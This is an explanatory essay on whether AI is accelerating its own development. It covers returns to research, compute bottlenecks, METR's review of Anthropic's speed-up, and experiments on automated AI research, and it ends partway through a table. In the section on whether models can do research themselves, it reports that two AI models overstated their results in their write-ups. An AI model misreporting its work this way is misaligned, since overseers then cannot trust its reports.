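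They think software could go well beyond human efficiency. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in thirty years, far too few by the rules developers use for language models. If those rules applied to brains, a better balance between connections and data could match the brain's performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing. Carefully chosen lessons would help too, as would learning methods that don't depend on slow signals between neurons. Together, they estimate, these gains put the limit between a million and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of software when AI takes over the research, though they admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain.

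More chips could keep progress going after software gains slow, but new chip factories take years to build and need new power plants too. If a one-gigawatt data center doubled its power use every year, within about twelve years it would need as much electricity as the whole world now generates. But AI could speed up chip design, factory construction and the wider economy. For this reason, Lifland thinks superintelligence is more likely to arrive within three years of full coding automation than the AI Futures Model implies.

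Chips can also get more efficient, up to a point. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An Nvidia H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, chips could become about 200,000 times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

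After that, growth would require more energy. If humanity's energy use doubled every year, it would exceed the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. Ord notes that reaching other stars wouldn't restore exponential growth. Nothing can travel faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time.

These limits mean that the growth must eventually flatten into something like an S-curve. In the simplest version,

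$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. Suppose that $A$ starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, that human level is 100, and that the ceiling is a million. The curve passes human level in the seventh year. After ten years it is only 0.1% below a pure exponential, and it doesn't reach half the ceiling until about year 20. It finally levels off at 10,000 times the human level. Nothing in the equation ties $K$ to human ability.

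If Davidson and Houlden are even roughly right about software, AI could become far better than humans at AI research before reaching a limit. They cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

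The ceiling may be much lower in other areas. Ord argues that AI could run out of suitable training data for some skills, or that neural networks could be a poor design compared with methods nobody has discovered. Some measures can reach infinity without AI becoming superhuman. An infinite time horizon on METR's tests would mean only that a system completes that kind of task perfectly, however long it is. Some tasks also leave little or no room above human level. Many people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and small measurement errors would limit how far ahead even a superintelligence could forecast the weather.

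## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

Software may be far from its limits, but a fully automated loop accelerates towards them only while the returns to research, $r$, stay above 1. Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research behind it. If a program's efficiency doubles every year while the amount of research doubles every two years, then $r$ is 2. Researchers disagree about what to count as progress and as research.

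### Falling productivity outside AI

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its data include the eighteenfold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014 that Thorstad cites. Chips were improving no faster at the end of that period, so each researcher added about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

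The same figures imply that the returns to chip research were far above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, so $r$ was about 5. Tom Davidson's estimates, which Eth and Davidson cite, are about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though they may be somewhat too high. If the researchers had been machines whose number doubled whenever the number of transistors on a chip did, chip progress would have accelerated even as each researcher achieved less.

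Returns to research look much lower across the whole economy. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and his co-authors found an $r$ of about 0.32 for the United States, and Epoch AI's attempt to replicate the result gave 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes about nine times as much research as the one before, so a machine workforce that only doubled each time would fall further behind.

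Some of this decline may be specific to human researchers. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes, quotes the economist Benjamin Jones's calculation that a typical research worker in 2000 contributed about 30% as much to productivity as one in 1900. Jones thinks one reason is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He estimates that great innovators started active research at about age 23 at the beginning of the twentieth century and about 31 at the end. Developers can copy a trained model instead of educating each new AI researcher from scratch, so estimates based on human research may understate what AI could achieve, although copying doesn't help if the remaining ideas are harder.

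### Estimates for software

Software research resembles AI research more closely than work on crops or medicines does. The table shows estimates by Epoch AI and, in the last row, by Eth and Davidson.

| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of research | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Playing strength, converted into equivalent computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
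| Linear programming | Efficiency of solving programs | Authors of relevant papers | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computing needed for training | Authors of relevant papers | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed for training | Authors of relevant papers | 1.6 |
| Logical satisfiability problems | Efficiency of solving programs | Authors of relevant papers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Median efficiency gain on large problems | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | About 4 |

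The chess estimate is based on the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record how much each accepted change raises its rating. Epoch AI calculated how much extra computing time would have produced the same gains, and compared that with the number of tests the developers ran. The standard error is 0.15, and an $r$ of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

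For the next four fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate for progress and a count of authors as a measure of research. It started from a wide range of plausible values for $r$ and used this single comparison to narrow the range. One data point can't narrow it much, and can't show whether the underlying model fits. For image recognition, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. All four central estimates are above 1, but none significantly, and Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than any of them.

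Some of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of progress. The loop depends on how much compute a finished system needs to run, but the image-recognition estimate measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn.

Eth and Davidson get their figure for algorithms in general by dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees. They recommend treating it with especially great caution. For AI, they adjust the estimates above upward. Including better ways of adapting and running a trained model, along with better training methods, might double $r$, and including new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their best guess for $r$ in recent AI research is therefore between 1 and 4, but both adjustments are judgments rather than measurements.

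Counting authors also misses some of the research that contributed. Language models use residual connections, which came from image recognition, so a count of papers about language would leave out the people who developed them, as well as computing power. If a missing input grew faster than the number of authors, the true $r$ is lower than the estimate, and if it grew more slowly, $r$ is higher. Computing power has grown very fast, which suggests that the estimates are too high, but nobody has measured all the missing inputs.

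Newer spending data point to diminishing returns in AI as well. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since chips kept improving even as ideas for improving them got harder to find.

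More statistics of this kind may not settle the question, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together throughout the history of modern AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because that experiment would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost as much as doubling both, computing power is not much of a bottleneck.

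### What if computing power stays fixed?

AI researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If AI suddenly supplied a million researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

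Economists often describe such limits with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one input can replace another equally easily whatever the amounts:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$F$ is the total research effort, $L$ is labour and $E$ is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. Labour and computing power have equal weight, and $\rho$ measures how easily they can replace each other. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour increases while computing power stays fixed.

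| $\rho$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6× | 96× | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |

When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With $\rho = -0.2$, even an unlimited number of researchers can raise progress by a factor of at most $(1/2)^{-5} = 32$. Tenfold labour gives similar results for $\rho = 0.2$ and $\rho = -0.2$, although only $\rho = -0.2$ imposes a ceiling. Data from companies that have merely doubled or tripled their staff would therefore be of little use for predicting what happens after full automation.

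A 32-fold increase would fit a year of research into less than two weeks, so research could speed up enormously even with a compute bottleneck. But once extra labour adds almost nothing, research effort stops growing while the remaining ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

The ceiling also depends on the weights of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their spending sensibly, the weights should be about one-third for labour and two-thirds for computing power, which lowers the ceiling for $\rho = -0.2$ from 32 to about 8.

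Even if $\rho$ is 0 and there is no ceiling, fixed computing power weakens the loop. If the AI workforce has a weight of one-third, doubling it raises research effort by only 26%, and the loop behaves as if $r$ were a third of its measured value. This lowers the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition to about 0.5. Of the software estimates, only those for logical satisfiability and for algorithms in general stay above 1.

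This calculation assumes that the same chips can only run a fixed amount of useful experimentation. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In the formula, $E$ would then grow with efficiency, and the loop could recover its full strength without new chips.

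Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by removing bugs beforehand, choosing tests more carefully and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. Small runs can often replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Some improvements, such as better instructions for a model or better software tools around it, need few large experiments. Still, they accept that fixed hardware would reduce the returns, and lower their best guess for $r$ to between 0.5 and 2. That range allows for either a fast acceleration or a fairly quick fade.

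The returns to AI research depend heavily on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can only learn whether an idea works by training a model with a tenth of the leading model's computing power, better algorithms would make both models more capable but wouldn't let the company's chips run more tests. If the test model only has to reach a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-3's, the same chips can run more and more tests as algorithms improve.

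In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and computing power replace each other at leading AI companies by looking at how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. When they counted total research computing, labour replaced it easily, which would mean no ceiling. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models, each input was of little use without the other, which would mean a severe bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, but they still show that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models.

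### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Computing power might limit progress even if AI could invent new algorithms without running experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and they estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved by about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that efficiency and training compute aren't independent.

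They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula for capability $C$, given algorithms of quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $T$ is 10. Improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Further improvement has no effect until the developer gets more computing power. If $T$ then rises to 20 and the algorithms are already good enough, capability jumps to 400. In this case, automated researchers could produce a huge number of excellent ideas that nobody had the hardware to use.

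However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed number of chips. Academic researchers with small budgets already look for such methods to some extent, and other AI researchers could do the same if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware may still be feasible. The historical record can't show how well this shift would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

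### Data and judgment

Like Epoch AI, the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, automated researchers would have to keep finding or producing better data, not just better code. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-off gain, but Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, since AI could help design the tasks and simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error.

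An analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues gives another reason for optimism. They concluded that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve the shortage of data, most reliably in fields such as programming and mathematics, where AI can generate new problems and a computer can check the answers. AI can't generate the results of a drug trial this way.

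Research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth running, and this could become a bottleneck if people still had to supply it.

METR's experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, shows what such a limit might look like. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but they suggest that a company can't buy much more progress just by running the same agents for longer. A more capable model might still find further improvements.

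There is also evidence that AI's judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. But a 2026 study found weaknesses in how AI chose and carried out research.

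Experts disagree about how long the remaining weaknesses will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. In Smith's summary of the argument, mathematics and AI research both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields, and both let AI practice on problems with checkable answers. The comparison is a reason to expect rapid progress on well-defined parts of AI research. But a computer can check many proofs for very little money, while the value of a new training method may become clear only after an expensive experiment. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make research easier, but doesn't think self-improvement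 will lead to a fast takeoff.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop already is, rather than predicting what full automation would do. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If several loops feed the same quantity, their strengths add up.

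The main loop has three links. More research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research effort. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{capability gain from efficiency} \times \text{research gain from capability} > 1$$

To estimate the return to research, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 3× a year in a 2024 estimate, and research inputs also grew about 3× a year, so the return is 1. These inputs include computing power for experiments, unlike the number of authors used in Epoch AI's estimates.

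They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate from the relationship between models' scores and training compute that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must lead to another doubling of research effort, or about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

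Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual productivity gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same period to reach the threshold.

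The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Engineers were judging their own output, and labour is only part of what research needs. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, and the gain was probably rising during that time. If productivity went from twofold to fourfold over the last five points, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, and the loop would have been only about a tenth short of the strength it needed.

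The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency has been growing 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's recent best guess, and research inputs still grow 3× a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. An average gain of 9% would then be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than 3× a year, in which case 2.1 is too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

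Other feedback loops, such as spending the revenue from better AI on more chips, could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone is below 1. Making AI cheaper to run could also help by allowing more agents to run, but the NanoGPT results suggest this effect is currently weak, because the extra agents would soon run out of improvements they could find.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a fourfold gain over 16 points, imply that the loop has about 56% of the required strength and would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

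The most likely explanation is a different assumption about how much AI already helps. The table varies only this assumption and keeps the paper's other figures. In the last two rows, people's work makes up a third of research costs, so speeding it up has a smaller effect on research as a whole.

| Assumed effect of AI over 16 points | Productivity gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
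|---|---|---|
| All research 4 times as productive | 9% | 1.8× |
| All research twice as productive | 4% | 3.6× |
| All research 1.4 times as productive | 2% | 7× |
| People's work 4 times as productive | 3% | 5× |
| People's work twice as productive | 1.5% | 11× |

Technical workers reported the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey in early 2026, so Naam's range of 5 to 10 fits a cautious reading of the same evidence. His range is probably more realistic than 1.8 as an average since early 2025, because getting 1.8 requires assuming that the engineers' fourfold estimate is accurate and applies to all research. His range could still be too pessimistic about the latest models if the gain per point has been rising quickly.

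Naam's other arguments need updating too. He wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. That falls far short of a runaway process, and the estimate relies on data that aren't public, but it is hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as the bottom rows of the table imply.

Naam has a stronger case against forecasts that treat benchmark results as a guide to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that benchmark scores would predict with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the predicted one. AI can still speed up research considerably by doing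 many small jobs, so a short horizon doesn't by itself make the feedback loop weak. But if benchmark scores rise faster than the ability to do real research, each new point on the index will add less to research productivity than the last.

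## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

The most direct test of whether AI speeds up technical work is to time people with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

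That finding applied to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their code thoroughly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range still included no effect. Many developers now withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

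The first trial still matters because it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of people's impressions of their own productivity, or of counts that don't measure progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would mean AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

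### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal records. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and studying benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The scores covered unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to test those models itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

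Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the real figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the case that METR could publish rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well.

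The range is so wide because the index depends on estimates of how hard each benchmark is, and those estimates require an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. If the hard tests that separate the newest models are closer together in difficulty than assumed, those models have advanced by fewer points and the speed-up is smaller.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the Anthropic-only estimate is probably the better guide. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the speed-up.

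Including unreleased models strengthens the evidence for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't test these models, so they can't check this part of the evidence.

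They can't check most of the rest either. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

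Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. This is a reasonable inference, because METR based its judgment on more than the index. But METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure how to combine it. Such evidence can support a best guess of 2 without ruling out 1.3.

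Anthropic has conflicting interests in whether AI is found to be speeding up research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress would appeal to investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. But a finding that AI is speeding up research dramatically would trigger commitments in the company's safety policy. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, which limits how much these interests could bias the findings, but Anthropic decided which records to provide.

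### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that other factors probably played a large role when growth sped up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation. Bigger training runs had already been improving models, so they could explain the acceleration only if their size had started growing faster. METR had the internal compute records to check this. The little public evidence fits its conclusion, since most Claude models released in 2026 took far less compute to train than Grok 4 did a year earlier.

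Other explanations are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was getting the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, which would also explain a break in late 2025. METR's account is compatible with this only if those gains faded during 2026 while AI's contribution grew, because otherwise the overall pace would have kept climbing. A single straight line fitted to the whole year can't show whether one cause replaced another.

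Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit because of the computing power that goes into experiments, as opposed to training the finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

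$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes labour $K$ times as productive and the company responds by multiplying research compute by $K$. Progress then becomes $K$ times as fast, with labour contributing 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute 45%. METR's 80% therefore splits into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. If the overall pace doubled, AI multiplied it by about 1.36, compute by 1.28, and everything else by 1.15.

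The split assumes that the company scaled up its research computing in proportion, at no rising cost. The extra chips may be expensive or have to be diverted from serving paying customers, so Anthropic may have added fewer, which would leave AI with a larger share. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes more than research. Steady fourfold annual growth can't by itself explain a change of pace, because spending was also rising quickly before October 2025.

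METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If AI had not improved, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra research chips, so AI is in a sense responsible for both parts of the gain. But if the supply of chips stopped growing, only the part that comes directly from AI could continue. Tadepalli's lower figure is therefore more relevant for predicting whether AI progress could reinforce itself without more hardware.

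The interviews give this argument some support. Brinsa reports that one researcher said coding up a single idea used to take a day or more, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. Those experiments need compute. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that were literally true and research compute had stayed fixed, Greenblatt's formula would imply that software progress was almost four times as fast. The 2025 trial is a good reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence, as METR did.

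### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report, as Benzinga (2026) summarizes it, that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company adopted and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that assessment because models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further gains.

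According to Brinsa, the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a two-part threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no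 part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic already has.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and no measurement now available could establish whether the company was above or below the threshold of 2 that day. A warning that depends on an exact threshold needs either a better measure or a lower threshold.

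METR had found weaker evidence behind the previous report. Its May 2026 review agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared elsewhere since the model's release. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that offered coarse answer choices and counted a missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and ignored the possibility that research would speed up a great deal before then, which became METR's main finding six months later.

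### Why did Google DeepMind see no acceleration?

In October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

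Weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research each year just to maintain its pace. That extra research used to come from more staff and chips. If AI now supplies much of it, DeepMind's index could keep rising in the same straight line, though it would rise more slowly without AI. Kavukcuoglu was also discussing how often Gemini models come out, and a company can release models more often with a smaller improvement in each.

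This only partly resolves the conflict. DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually good score to computing power and organization, but soon afterwards Kavukcuoglu described self-improvement as a leading cause of the recent gains. It is hard to judge from an interview how much each cause contributed, and neither account included data that would settle the question.

The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic may be real. Anthropic could be getting more out of its coding agents or spending a larger share of its computing on them, or it may have had more room to speed up after a slow 2024 and 2025. METR's 1.4 for models from all developers is compatible with a rapid speed-up at one company and little or none at another. But the two companies use different indexes, so their figures may not be comparable. Several figures that people quote in this debate don't measure the pace of AI progress.

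| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | How much faster employees feel at their own work |
| 8 times | Anthropic's code records, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code per engineer per day |
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 |
| Just under 2 times | Anthropic's private risk report, August 2026 | The company's own estimate of its research speed-up |
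| No significant change | Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Growth in a different internal index |

The first two rows describe steps in the research process. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish, and may learn from it that the idea was bad.

### Can models do the research themselves?

METR's account is mostly about AI helping people, though Anthropic staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of training. In two experiments in 2026, AI did the work without people.

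In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

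The test is harsh because Epoch AI compared the models with a human success. Most human attempts to invent a better training method also fail, and nobody publishes them. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same problem and budget without telling them that a good answer existed. Even so, results of 2% and 15% suggest that models of that generation could not replace the people who come up with new methods. The newer models' results also show why each new generation must be tested against a new human discovery, since a model can recall a method that is in its training data.

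Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but Anthropic's employees describe the same pattern, in which AI is taking over the implementation while people decide what to try and judge the results.

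These failures don't contradict METR's finding. A research project might take a person ten days, eight of them spent on programming. If AI did the programming in one day and the person did everything else as before, the project would take about three days. It would go more than three times as fast even if the AI contributed no good ideas. However quickly the AI programmed, though, the project could go at most five times as fast, because the person's other work would still take two days. AI that speeds up only the programming can therefore produce a large speed-up, but one that soon stops growing.

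METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured this sort of help in a third experiment. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means adapting an already trained model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from switching models. Because of the random assignment, the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed, and because everyone had AI, nobody had to be persuaded to work without it. But it was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, and making code run faster is close to what these models do best.

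### A single jump or a feedback loop?

If a company's progress doubles in speed once and then stays at the new pace, its growth on the index is still a straight line, only steeper. In a feedback loop, each improvement would raise the pace again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this forecast assumes that the current acceleration compounds.

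The table shows how hard it is to tell three cases apart early on. It measures progress in years at the old pace and starts when the pace has just doubled. In the first case, the extra speed halves every year, as it might if the easy gains from coding agents run out. In the second, the pace stays doubled. In the third, the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress.

| Time from now | Extra speed fades | Pace stays doubled | Pace compounds |
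|---|---|---|---|
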